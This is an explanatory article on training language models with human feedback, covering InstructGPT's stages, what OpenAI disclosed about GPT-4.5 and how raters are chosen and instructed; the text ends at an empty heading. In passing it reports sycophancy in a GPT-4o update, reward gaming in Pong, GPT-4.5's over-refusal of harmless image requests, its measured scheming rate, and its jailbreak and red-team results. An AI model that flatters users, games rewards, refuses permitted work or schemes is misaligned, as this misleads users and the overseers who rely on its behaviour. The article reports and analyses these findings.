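# Training language models with human feedback: how it is done, what OpenAI described for GPT-4.5, and where human raters fail

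## How people take part in training a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies such as OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, build one in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it taken from the internet. In post-training, which covers all later training, developers turn the pretrained model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Developers use people's views about what makes a good answer mostly in post-training. People write example answers, compare answers the model has produced, try out finished versions and rate replies in everyday use. The best-known way of using their judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce answers that score highly on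 a measure of what people prefer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that over 100 experts advised on, describes pretraining as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It describes post-training as moderately demanding in computing power but "highly labour-intensive".

### Why a pretrained model is not yet an assistant

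In January 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI (work on making models do what people intend), told reporters what GPT-3, a pretrained model, might do if asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. According to *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022), it might well continue with similar requests, such as one to explain climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), it might explain gravity or relativity instead. Leike said this happens because the model predicts how the text would continue on a web page, and a page with one such request may well list others.

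In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) distinguish the objective of predicting the next piece of a web page from that of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A model can do very well at prediction and still make up facts, produce abusive text or ignore the request.

A pretrained model often already has the abilities that post-training brings out. Users could get GPT-3 to answer a request by putting a few worked examples before it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes post-training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, since post-training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining. That figure is from 2022, and Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability now come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing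 power when the model is used.

### One prompt through four stages

Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT, a family of models that started from GPT-3. The Moon request shows how their method works. Only the final answer below comes from OpenAI's model, and the earlier answers are illustrations.

First, a contractor reads a request, works out what the person who wrote it probably wants, and writes a good reply, such as three short sentences about the Moon landing. The developers then train the pretrained model to imitate these replies by raising the probability it assigns to each word in them. This is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and for InstructGPT it used about 13,000 prompts. After this training, the model tends to answer a request instead of adding similar requests. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had already described a weakness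 of imitation. The training objective treats a made-up fact and a harmless choice between synonyms as the same sort of error, and it pushes the model to copy poor examples along with good ones.

Preference comparisons, which record that a person chose one of two answers to the same prompt, supply what imitation lacks. The fine-tuned model writes several replies to the Moon request. One might be a lecture on orbital mechanics, another might be simple but claim that the astronauts stayed for a month, and a third might be short and correct. A rater, a person paid to judge model answers for training, ranks them from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters four to nine answers at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. Ranking saves effort because one ranking of four answers gives six comparisons, and one of nine gives 36. Raters have to recognise the best answer, but they don't have to be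 able to write it.

The last stage of training requires a rating for every answer the model tries, which is more than people can supply. The developers therefore use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. The reward model can then score a new explanation of the Moon landing that no person has read.

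In the reinforcement learning stage, the model being trained, which researchers call the policy, receives a prompt and writes an answer. The reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 31,000 prompts and no new human judgements. A penalty kept the policy close to the fine-tuned model, in part because a reward model's scores are less trustworthy for answers unlike any that raters have judged. Developers can repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the improved policy's answers and training a new reward model on them, though most of InstructGPT's comparisons were of answers from the fine-tuned models.

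After this training, according to Axios, InstructGPT answered the Moon request with "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", and added that they sent the pictures back for everyone to see. A child can follow this answer, though it doesn't mention a rocket or a landing.

### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

The method came to language models from work on robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on tasks that people can judge but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A program fitted a reward function to these choices, and the system trained to maximise it while people kept making comparisons. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips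 with 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour.

They also tested the method on tasks where a true score existed but was hidden from the system. On simulated robots, training with 700 comparisons worked almost as well as training on the true score. Results on Atari games were mixed even with 5,500 comparisons, and in Qbert the system that learned from people never got past the first level. The researchers preferred comparisons to numerical scores because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons. When they collected all the comparisons before training instead of during it, the system sometimes found odd ways to satisfy the learned reward. In Pong, it learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to endless rallies.

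Stiennon and colleagues used human feedback to train models to summarize posts on the discussion site Reddit, collecting more than 64,000 comparisons between summaries. Raters preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large, which had learned only by imitation, 43% of the time. Some of the gain came from length, because the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference for them by about 5%.

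Ouyang and colleagues then extended this training from one task to whatever OpenAI's customers typed in. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. These contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to answers from GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (give or take 3 points). When GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They also preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only what the input contains, such as summarising, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

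The headline figure may be slightly too high, because most of the test prompts came from people already using early InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, and the judges were largely the people whose judgements had trained the model. However, Ouyang and colleagues got similar results with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and with new contractors who had produced no training data. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests, and it produced more abusive text than GPT-3 when a prompt explicitly asked for it. OpenAI still made InstructGPT the default model in its service for paying customers.

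### More reward signals since 2022

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning relied on one reward model, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) describes using reward signals from several sources. OpenAI first fine-tunes a pretrained model on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", then runs reinforcement learning with these signals. The signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether the answers fit the Model Spec (OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The choice and weighting of signals shape how the finished model behaves.

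Some answers can be scored without a human judge. In mathematics or programming, a developer can check an answer against a known solution, and training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. No program can check in that way whether a six-year-old would understand an account of the Moon landing. For tasks of that sort, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preference comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision. A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. One for the Moon request might require that the answer mention the astronauts' landing, use only everyday words and stop after three sentences. Another language model usually scores the answer on each criterion, and as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, the reward then depends heavily on how good that judge is.

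Bengio and colleagues report that people still do a large part of the work in post-training, though their share is falling. They list RLHF as one of two prominent kinds of reinforcement learning at this stage, alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers are also turning to synthetic data, which algorithms or models generate, and this is making post-training less dependent on human labour. Bengio and colleagues add that public information about how developers build the most advanced models is limited, so nobody outside the companies can say how large the human share is.

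Trying to please users can lead to sycophancy, which means agreeing with users, flattering them or validating their feelings at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. For example, an assistant is being sycophantic if a user insists that the Moon landing was staged and it replies that this is a perceptive point. Users may well give such a reply a thumbs-up, and OpenAI said that ratings of this kind probably contributed when an April 2025 update made its GPT-4o model noticeably sycophantic.

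### Who does what

Some people write example answers for the model to imitate, so it can pick up their habits of tone and length, although existing models now do part of this writing. Raters judge answers that a model wrote, and their choices influence the model being trained only through a reward. Similar judgements are also used outside training. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) lists safety filters, benchmarks and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into misbehaving. It argues that all of these uses assume that human judgements give a valid signal when properly combined.

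Other people write the instructions that raters follow, settle doubtful cases and choose which reward signals count. Few users hear of them, but their influence is large. Ouyang and colleagues answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and told them to reward answers that admit uncertainty. The researchers suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. For example, it generated the answer that nobody could accurately predict what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The researchers also had raters put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

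Testers judge a candidate or finished model to help its makers decide what to do with it. At OpenAI they include in-house specialists who spend time with each new version before launch, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". A tester's verdict can hold back a release without changing the model. One person can hold several of these roles. The InstructGPT contractors, for example, wrote example answers, ranked outputs and then evaluated the result.

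Ordinary users also take part, often without thinking of it as work. Most of InstructGPT's training prompts came from customers who tried early models on OpenAI's website, where a recurring notice told them that the company might train on what they typed. Their requests therefore largely determined which tasks the model was trained on. ChatGPT users rate answers with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some see a trial version before everyone else.

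Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" in any wider sense. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. The customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

### Two meanings of "human collaboration"

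The phrase "human collaboration" can refer to people working on a model's training, as in all the roles above, or to a model trained to work well with people. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), which announced the model released that February, uses the phrase in the second sense. Its passage headed "Training for human collaboration" is about teaching models to understand what people need and intend, and about conversation that feels natural.

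People took part in training GPT-4.5, through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF like that used for GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's announcement. But in the section on human collaboration, OpenAI describes training with data derived from smaller models. A model can therefore learn part of how it deals with people from other models. Human feedback can also train a system that never has to work with people, such as the robot that learned to backflip in 2017 from 900 human judgements.

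## What OpenAI described for GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a research preview, partly to see how people would use it. The main sources on how OpenAI made it are the launch post and the system card, a document on training and safety tests published the same day (OpenAI, 2025). Both contain only a few sentences about post-training. OpenAI used SFT and RLHF like those behind GPT-4o, its general-purpose model at the time, along with "new supervision techniques". It also developed ways of training larger models "with data derived from smaller models".

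OpenAI says its techniques that use smaller models improved GPT-4.5's understanding of nuance, natural conversation and steerability, which is how well a model follows directions about what to do and how to do it. It attributes the model's broader knowledge to larger-scale pretraining. GPT-4.5 replies straight away, whereas a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 first works through intermediate steps.

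According to VentureBeat, OpenAI researchers said in the launch video that data generated by smaller models had improved GPT-4.5's "world model", roughly what it has learned about how the world works. This claim is more about knowledge than conversation, and the data may have been used in pretraining as well as post-training. The system card discusses the techniques under a heading about alignment, which suggests post-training.

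According to the system card, OpenAI collected examples in which a user's message conflicted with the system message, the instructions a developer gives a model in advance, and trained GPT-4.5 to follow the system message. In one test, the model had system instructions to act as a maths tutor and not give away the answer, and the user tried to trick it into revealing it. GPT-4.5 passed 77% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-4o and 95% for o1.

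### Two replies to a failed test

To illustrate GPT-4.5's conversational style, OpenAI published two replies to a user who is going through a tough time after failing a test. GPT-4.5 replies in four short sentences. It sympathises, says that one test doesn't reflect who the user is, and asks whether they want to talk about it or just need a distraction. The other reply sympathises in one sentence, then lists six numbered suggestions, such as working out what went wrong, asking the teacher about extra credit and drawing up a study plan. It ends by pointing to support services. Engadget's *OpenAI's new GPT-4.5 model is a better, more natural conversationalist* attributes the longer style to OpenAI's previous models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini.

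Neither reply contains a mistake, but they reflect different assumptions about what the person wants. OpenAI thinks a short reply and a question suit this message better. Many people would probably agree, though a student with a resit on Friday might prefer the list. GPT-4.5 asks whether the person wants to talk or be distracted, but doesn't offer advice. As with the Moon request, no answer key could settle which reply is better.

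A second pair of replies, to a question about space exploration, shows that a shorter answer can be more one-sided. GPT-4.5 argues that exploring space is essential, and mentions the view that Earth's problems should come first only to rebut it. The other reply is much longer, raises ethical and economic doubts, and asks for the user's opinion. OpenAI presented the pair as evidence that GPT-4.5 is "more succinct and conversational".

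### What the testers preferred

OpenAI reported that its human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 57.0% of everyday queries, 63.2% of professional queries and 56.8% of creative queries.

The query-type labels need some care because they come from a chart, and the text of OpenAI's post gives only the numbers. DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4.5*, a third-party summary, matches the numbers to the query types as above. In *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reported the same range from OpenAI's chart on launch day, with GPT-4.5 winning between 56.8% and 63.2% of the time. Helicone's *GPT 4.5 Released*, a vendor's blog post, gives different figures of 70.8% for professional queries, 58.4% for creative ones and 56.9% for everyday ones. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, spoke of about 60% for everyday use and almost 70% for knowledge work in an interview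 with Kantrowitz (2025), *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*. The higher numbers might come from an earlier round of testing, but that is a guess. DeepBenchmark, Helicone and Chen all put professional work highest, which supports the labels, and the figures in OpenAI's own post are the safest to use.

A win rate of 57% means that, of every 100 everyday queries, testers preferred GPT-4.5's answer on 57 and GPT-4o's on 43, assuming they had to choose one. Two equally good models would each get 50. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two models' scores is the natural logarithm of 57/43, or about 0.28. The same formula gives about 0.54 for the professional queries, and about 1.7 for the 85% that InstructGPT reached against GPT-3 in 2022. So testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o, but by a far smaller margin than the first round of human feedback had produced.

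The 57% preference rate doesn't measure how much better the preferred answers were. GPT-4.5 could have been slightly better on nearly every query, or clearly better on 14 in 100 and no different on the other 86. In the second case, testers would split evenly on those 86, and 14 plus 43 is also 57.

OpenAI published very little about the testers. The system card mentions "internal testers" who found the model warm and intuitive, but OpenAI did not specify whether the same people made the comparisons. Techzine called the comparison a "blind taste test", meaning that testers did not know which model wrote which answer, but OpenAI's post does not mention blinding. The post also omits the number of comparisons, so readers can't work out how much of a seven-point lead might be chance.

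Some of the public preferred GPT-4o. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left the company, posted answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and asked people to vote, and Willison reports that GPT-4o won four of the five rounds. This is weak evidence, because a model with a 43% chance of winning each round would win at least four of five about one time in nine. Karpathy himself thought GPT-4.5, which used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, was a little better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to.

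Even if the win rates are accurate, they cannot show that the new post-training worked, because GPT-4.5 also differed from GPT-4o in size and pretraining. The launch post puts the chart in its passage on training for human collaboration, but Chen, talking to Kantrowitz, linked the same preferences to the model's greater knowledge of the world. That explanation is plausible, since GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. To separate the two effects, testers would have to compare the same pretrained model with the old post-training and with the new, and OpenAI published no such comparison.

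### How a smaller model can supply training data

OpenAI did not say which smaller models it used or what they contributed. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.5 AI With More ‘Emotional Nuance’* reported that o1 had supplied synthetic data, while SiliconANGLE (2025) took OpenAI's wording as a hint that o3 had done so. A smaller model can help in at least three ways, and OpenAI may have used one or more of them.

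A smaller model that has already been through post-training can write example answers for a larger model's SFT, replacing answers written by people. The developer gives the smaller model thousands of prompts and keeps the best replies. For the failed-test message, a developer might draw twenty replies, discard those that lecture and keep those that ask a question. The larger model learns the smaller one's manner while keeping its own broader knowledge. Human judgement still influences the result indirectly, through the feedback that shaped the smaller model and the rule for choosing which replies to keep.

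A smaller model can also act as the reward model, scoring answers that a larger model writes. OpenAI had done this since InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train models of every size, including the one with 175 billion. They found that training a reward model of the full size was less stable and that using one would have required much more compute for reinforcement learning.

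Finally, a smaller model can write the candidate answers that people compare, and the raters' choices then train a reward model for the larger system. People make every judgement in the data. The developer can start collecting comparisons while the large model is still in pretraining, so the reward model is ready when it is needed. But the raters see the smaller model's mistakes, so the comparisons contain little information about the fewer, subtler mistakes the larger model may make.

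All three save money, which may be part of what OpenAI meant by "scalable". GPT-4.5 was expensive to run. Willison found that at launch developers paid $150 per million tokens (pieces of words) it generated, compared with $10 for GPT-4o, and that it took 112 seconds to answer one request for a drawing. Prices are not the same as OpenAI's own costs, but a fifteenfold difference suggests why a company would want a smaller model to do the writing where possible.

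### Weak teachers and inherited errors

If a smaller model teaches a larger one, the larger one may learn the smaller one's mistakes. OpenAI researchers studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a little over a year before GPT-4.5's release. They wanted to know what will happen when people have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the people.

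They first trained the small model on correct labels for a task, then had it label new examples, errors included. Next they trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave them a ceiling. They measured success as the share of the gap that the large model recovered:

share recovered = (large model taught by small − small model) ÷ (ceiling − small model)

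Suppose the small model gets 60% of answers right and the ceiling is 90%. A large model that reaches 75% after learning from the small one has recovered half the gap. A score of zero would mean that it did only as well as the small model.

On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2, released four years earlier. GPT-4 already had much of the relevant ability from pretraining, and the faulty labels were enough to bring it out. It recovered nearly 80% when an extra term in the training objective let it keep its own confident answers where they differed from the teacher's. But large models typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that methods like RLHF may scale poorly to models beyond human ability without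 further work.

A larger model may ignore many of a smaller model's mistakes if they are scattered at random, but it can learn systematic ones because they form a pattern. For example, if the smaller model accepts every false claim that a user states with confidence, the larger model learns to do the same from its answers. Similarly, a small reward model that favours long answers will push a larger policy towards length. People who check the data may miss such a habit because each answer looks reasonable by itself.

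OpenAI disbanded the team behind this research in May 2024, after its two leaders left. Neither GPT-4.5 document cites the paper, so the two projects are connected only by resemblance. The 2023 experiments tested how well weak supervision could work, while the GPT-4.5 techniques were part of making a product. Still, OpenAI said it hoped its work on GPT-4.5 would be a foundation for aligning more capable future models, which was also the aim of the earlier research.

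OpenAI reported filtering GPT-4.5's data for quality, personal information and harmful content. It did not report testing whether the model had picked up errors from the smaller models.

### Fewer people in the safety tests

OpenAI also replaced some human work in testing. To check whether GPT-4.5 refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, it used an autograder, a program that judges each answer. In the system card, OpenAI did not identify the model behind this autograder or report how often people agreed with it. For a separate set of questions on biological weapons, OpenAI used o1-preview as the grader, compared its verdicts with those of a biosecurity expert, and revised both the rubric and the grader in response.

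The scores below come from an early version of the system card, dated the day of the launch. They are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requests: no unsafe answer | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Standard requests: harmless ones answered | 71 | 79 | 71 |
| Harder requests: no unsafe answer | 83 | 92 | 85 |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous: answered | 89 | 92 | 85 |
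| Text with images: no unsafe answer | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Text with images: harmless ones answered | 48 | 96 | 31 |
| Jailbreaks written by people: resisted | 97 | 97 | 99 |
| Published jailbreaks, strongest tenth: safety score | 37 | 87 | 34 |

Jailbreaks are prompts that people write to get round a model's refusals. On most of these tests GPT-4.5 scored within a few points of GPT-4o, but on the strongest published jailbreaks it was far behind o1. Its clearest step backwards was over-refusal, or turning down harmless requests. When a harmless request included an image, GPT-4.5 refused about seven times in ten, compared with about half the time for GPT-4o and one time in 25 for o1. Taken at face value, the launch post's phrase about understanding "what humans mean" would suggest fewer such refusals.

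OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 inherits much of the refusal training developed for earlier models, which could explain why the scores are so similar. The model got better at conversation but not at judging what to refuse, which illustrates how separate the parts of post-training can be.

OpenAI red-teamed GPT-4.5 with attacks that people had devised while testing earlier models, instead of asking people to attack it directly. It considered the existing attacks still hard enough because no model was close to a perfect score. One set came from work on o3-mini and covers subjects such as extremism, self-harm and political persuasion. GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers on 51% of it and GPT-4o on 50%. A second set, on risky advice such as planning an attack, came from work on deep research, an OpenAI tool for long web searches. GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers on 46% of that set, GPT-4o on 40% and o1 on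 68%.

Reusing attacks saves labour and lets a developer compare models on the same prompts, but the results depend on where the attacks came from. On the first set o3-mini scored only 26%, which OpenAI called unsurprising because its testers had built the set against that model alone. For the same reason the set may be too easy for GPT-4.5, since prompts aimed at o3-mini's weak points would not reveal weaknesses that only GPT-4.5 has. GPT-4.5 might well have some, because it was trained to be warmer and to follow hints more closely.

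Outsiders did examine GPT-4.5 in other ways. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had access to an earlier version for seven days, and cautioned that tests of a finished model can give only limited assurance about safety. Apollo Research tested whether the model would scheme to reach a goal and found that it schemed less than o1 but more than GPT-4o.

### What OpenAI did not disclose

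For InstructGPT, OpenAI had published the number of contractors, how it selected them, the size of each dataset and much of the instructions that raters followed. It released none of this for GPT-4.5. The launch post and system card also omit the raters' languages and expertise, how often they agreed with one another, and what share of the data came from models. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. WIRED's *With GPT-4.5, OpenAI Trips Over Its Own AGI Ambitions* reports that the developers, when asked, would not say where the additional training data came from.

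If GPT-4.5 is better at conversation, the reason might be better raters, better instructions, better use of smaller models or a larger pretrained model, which limits what anyone can conclude from it about human feedback. An early version of the system card described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model". A spokesperson told VentureBeat that OpenAI removed the line because it was not accurate.

### What became of the model

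At launch, OpenAI called GPT-4.5 "not a replacement for GPT-4o" and was undecided about whether to keep offering it through the API, which outside developers use to build on its models. On 14 April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 and announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July, because the new model performed as well or better on many tasks at much lower cost. In ChatGPT, GPT-4.5 remained available to Pro subscribers as a legacy model after GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. By August 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, listed GPT-4.5 as having no public API.

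## Choosing raters, instructing them and checking their judgements

Other developers and researchers have described how they collect human judgements in more detail than OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. They have to choose the questions, the raters and the instructions, and each choice changes the data. This section uses the two replies to the student who failed a test as its example.

### Four ways to ask

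The quickest way to collect a judgement is to show a rater two answers and ask which is better. Christiano and colleagues found that people compare answers more consistently than they score them. But the choice alone doesn't record how strongly the rater prefers one answer. A rater who thinks GPT-4.5's four-sentence reply is exactly right and the six-point list is insulting leaves the same record as one who picks the same reply but can barely tell the two apart.

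Some projects therefore also ask how much better the preferred answer is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like an assistant to use what it remembers about them, offered raters five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". This adds little to the rater's work and gives the developer a hint about which choices the rater would make again.

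With a rating scale, people score each answer separately. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) gave people a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100. They hid the number so that people would not base each score on their earlier ones. They chose the slider because it captures how strongly someone feels, and because a developer can turn scores into a ranking but can't recover scores from a ranking. They accepted that scoring takes more thought than choosing between answers, which adds noise, and that two people who feel the same about an answer may give it different scores.

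The same people may express different preferences when a developer asks them to rate answers instead of comparing them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1971 psychology experiment in which people chose option A over option B but gave B the higher score.

A rater can also rewrite an answer. For example, a rater might keep the sympathy and the question in GPT-4.5's reply to the student and add an offer to help prepare for a resit. This gives the developer an example for the model to imitate and a comparison, since the rater presumably prefers the new version. The edit also shows what was wrong with the original, which a comparison alone does not. But rewriting takes much longer than choosing between answers and demands more skill.

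Finally, a rater can write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets. For the failed test, a rubric might give 5 points for acknowledging the student's disappointment and 3 for asking what the student wants, and take away 4 for offering more than two pieces of advice that nobody asked for. GPT-4.5's reply scores 8, and the longer reply scores 5 − 4 = 1. The rubric makes its author's opinion explicit, but the scores still depend on that opinion. An author who was thinking of a student with a resit on Friday might replace the penalty with 6 points for practical suggestions, and the longer reply would then win by 11 to 8.

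In the datasets behind *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), people wrote yes-or-no criteria that each test one thing, do not overlap and need no outside information to check. Rubrics for everyday prompts averaged 10.4 criteria, and expert-written rubrics for science and mathematics problems averaged 18.0. Long rubrics give a model in training more detailed feedback than a comparison can, because a comparison records only which answer was better. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), which used rubrics of 10 to 40 criteria for training, gives the example of an answer that meets 28 of 30 criteria and so earns a clearly different reward from one that meets 15.

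### Who answers

Developers can recruit ordinary people cheaply through sites such as Prolific, which finds participants for paid online studies. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) required raters to speak fluent English and to have had at least 95% of their past work approved. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid $14. Crowd workers can judge which reply to the student sounds kinder, but they may prefer a confident wrong answer about a contract clause or a drug dose because they lack the knowledge to see the error.

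A developer can instead select a smaller group of contractors, train them and keep them for months, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. They learn what the developer wants and can ask when they are unsure. But the model then learns the tastes of a few dozen people.

For professional subjects, developers increasingly hire professionals. *PRBench* (2025), which tests AI models on finance and law, is a well-documented example. Experts wrote criteria for each prompt and gave them nonzero whole-number weights from −10 to 10, so an answer could lose points for a harmful statement as well as gain them for a good one. They sorted the criteria into seven categories for finance and eight for law, including legal accuracy, procedural correctness and how well the answer applies the law to the facts. The project ran quality checks while the experts wrote. At the end, an independent expert marked each criterion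 "agree" or "disagree", and 93.9% received "agree".

That figure is high, but it doesn't show that two lawyers working separately would write the same rubric or give the same criterion the same weight, because it is easier to accept a written criterion than to think of it. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which generates rubrics for financial research automatically, also found that the expert rubrics in one benchmark list many facts that the question did not request. A model trained on these rubrics might learn to pad its answers with such facts.

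A larger example is HealthBench, a medical test that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped to build from 5,000 health conversations, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each criterion in the test sets out one expectation, such as sending the user to urgent care when the symptoms call for it, and carries positive or negative points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

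PRBench and HealthBench use rubrics to test models, and developers can use the same kind of rubric for training. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* found that expert rubrics are an efficient training signal and suggests why. Experts can try a prompt on a leading model and revise it until it is neither too easy nor too hard, since either extreme teaches the model little. They also work out what a user probably meant and word criteria so that an AI judge can apply them reliably. These explanations are plausible, but the paper does not test each one separately.

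Several companies now specialize in finding such experts. One of the largest is Mercor, founded in San Francisco in 2023. According to Fortune (2026), it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States, and claims on its website to pay an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day, which would cover roughly 23,000 hours of work. An AI system interviews applicants, and Mercor's staff then review the interviews. Those hired use detailed rubrics to grade a model's attempts at tasks such as writing a financial memo or drafting a legal brief.

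Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) lists lawyers, doctors, cooks and osteopaths among Mercor's contractors. It puts Mercor's value at $10 billion and its competitor Surge AI's at $25 billion in 2025. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* also reports rising demand for lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade answers. Most of these figures come from the companies or investors, and none measures the quality of the work.

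The average pay Mercor claims is about six times what *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid its crowd workers. This helps to explain the interest in rubrics, because another model can apply one expert's rubric to thousands of answers, whereas an expert who compares two answers produces only one judgement.

### What developers tell their raters

Raters need to know what "better" means. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. In the failed test example, a rater looking for emotional support would probably choose GPT-4.5's reply, and a rater looking for something actionable would probably choose the list. They might share the same values and both have read carefully, but disagree because they were answering different questions. Clearer instructions can remove this kind of disagreement.

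*ARISE-RL* (2026), which trains AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) against rubrics, describes the handbook given to its annotators. Six specialists, three in travel planning and three in research and academic writing, wrote the rubrics. The handbook, in Chinese and English, begins with the background to the task and what the agent should do for each request. It then sets the main rule, that each criterion must be a single, independently checkable claim with an explicit condition for passing.

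For example, "the plan is realistic" would break this rule, since two people could read it differently, but "the plan leaves at least two hours between landing and the first booking" would satisfy it. The handbook also explains the scoring scale with worked examples and shows how to write criteria about which tools the agent should use. It ends by telling annotators that the project will use the data only for academic research and will not disclose their personal details, and that they can withdraw at any time.

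The annotators were colleagues of the researchers and received no outside payment. Six colleagues can settle doubtful cases in person, but a supplier with thousands of contractors in different time zones depends much more on the handbook.

Some researchers deliberately don't tell raters what makes a good answer. Kirk and colleagues gave no such guidance because they wanted to learn what people think. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked for overall preference and took care not to suggest that more personalised answers were better. When raters with detailed rules disagree, the rules may be unclear or someone may be careless, but when raters have no rules, their disagreement is part of what the researchers set out to find. Strict rules usually raise agreement, but the model then learns the preferences of whoever wrote the rules.

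### Whose preferences the data contain

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to hear from a much wider group of people than InstructGPT's contractors. Between 22 November and 22 December 2023, they used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models.

Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted a language model to behave. The researchers then asked them to hold six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models answered each opening message, the participant scored every answer on the slider, and the conversation continued with the highest-scoring model. The researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so that length would not decide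 the scores. They also linked each score to a pseudonymous profile of the person who gave it, a link that most preference datasets lack.

Survey participants broadly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 on average on a scale from 0 to 100. They agreed far less on whether a model should reflect their own values, with ratings spread widely around an average of 54. Their survey answers were only weakly related to how they explained their choices in the conversations. A developer who writes principles from a survey may therefore train a different model from one who uses ratings, even if the same people provide both.

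PRISM still has gaps, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge. All the participants spoke English, and the sample is disproportionately White, Western and educated. The researchers ran 33 country studies to balance the regions, but they also recruited census-matched samples in the United Kingdom and the United States, which skews the full dataset towards those two countries. All participants were already registered with a site for paid online studies, so people with little internet access are probably missing.

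### Why raters disagree

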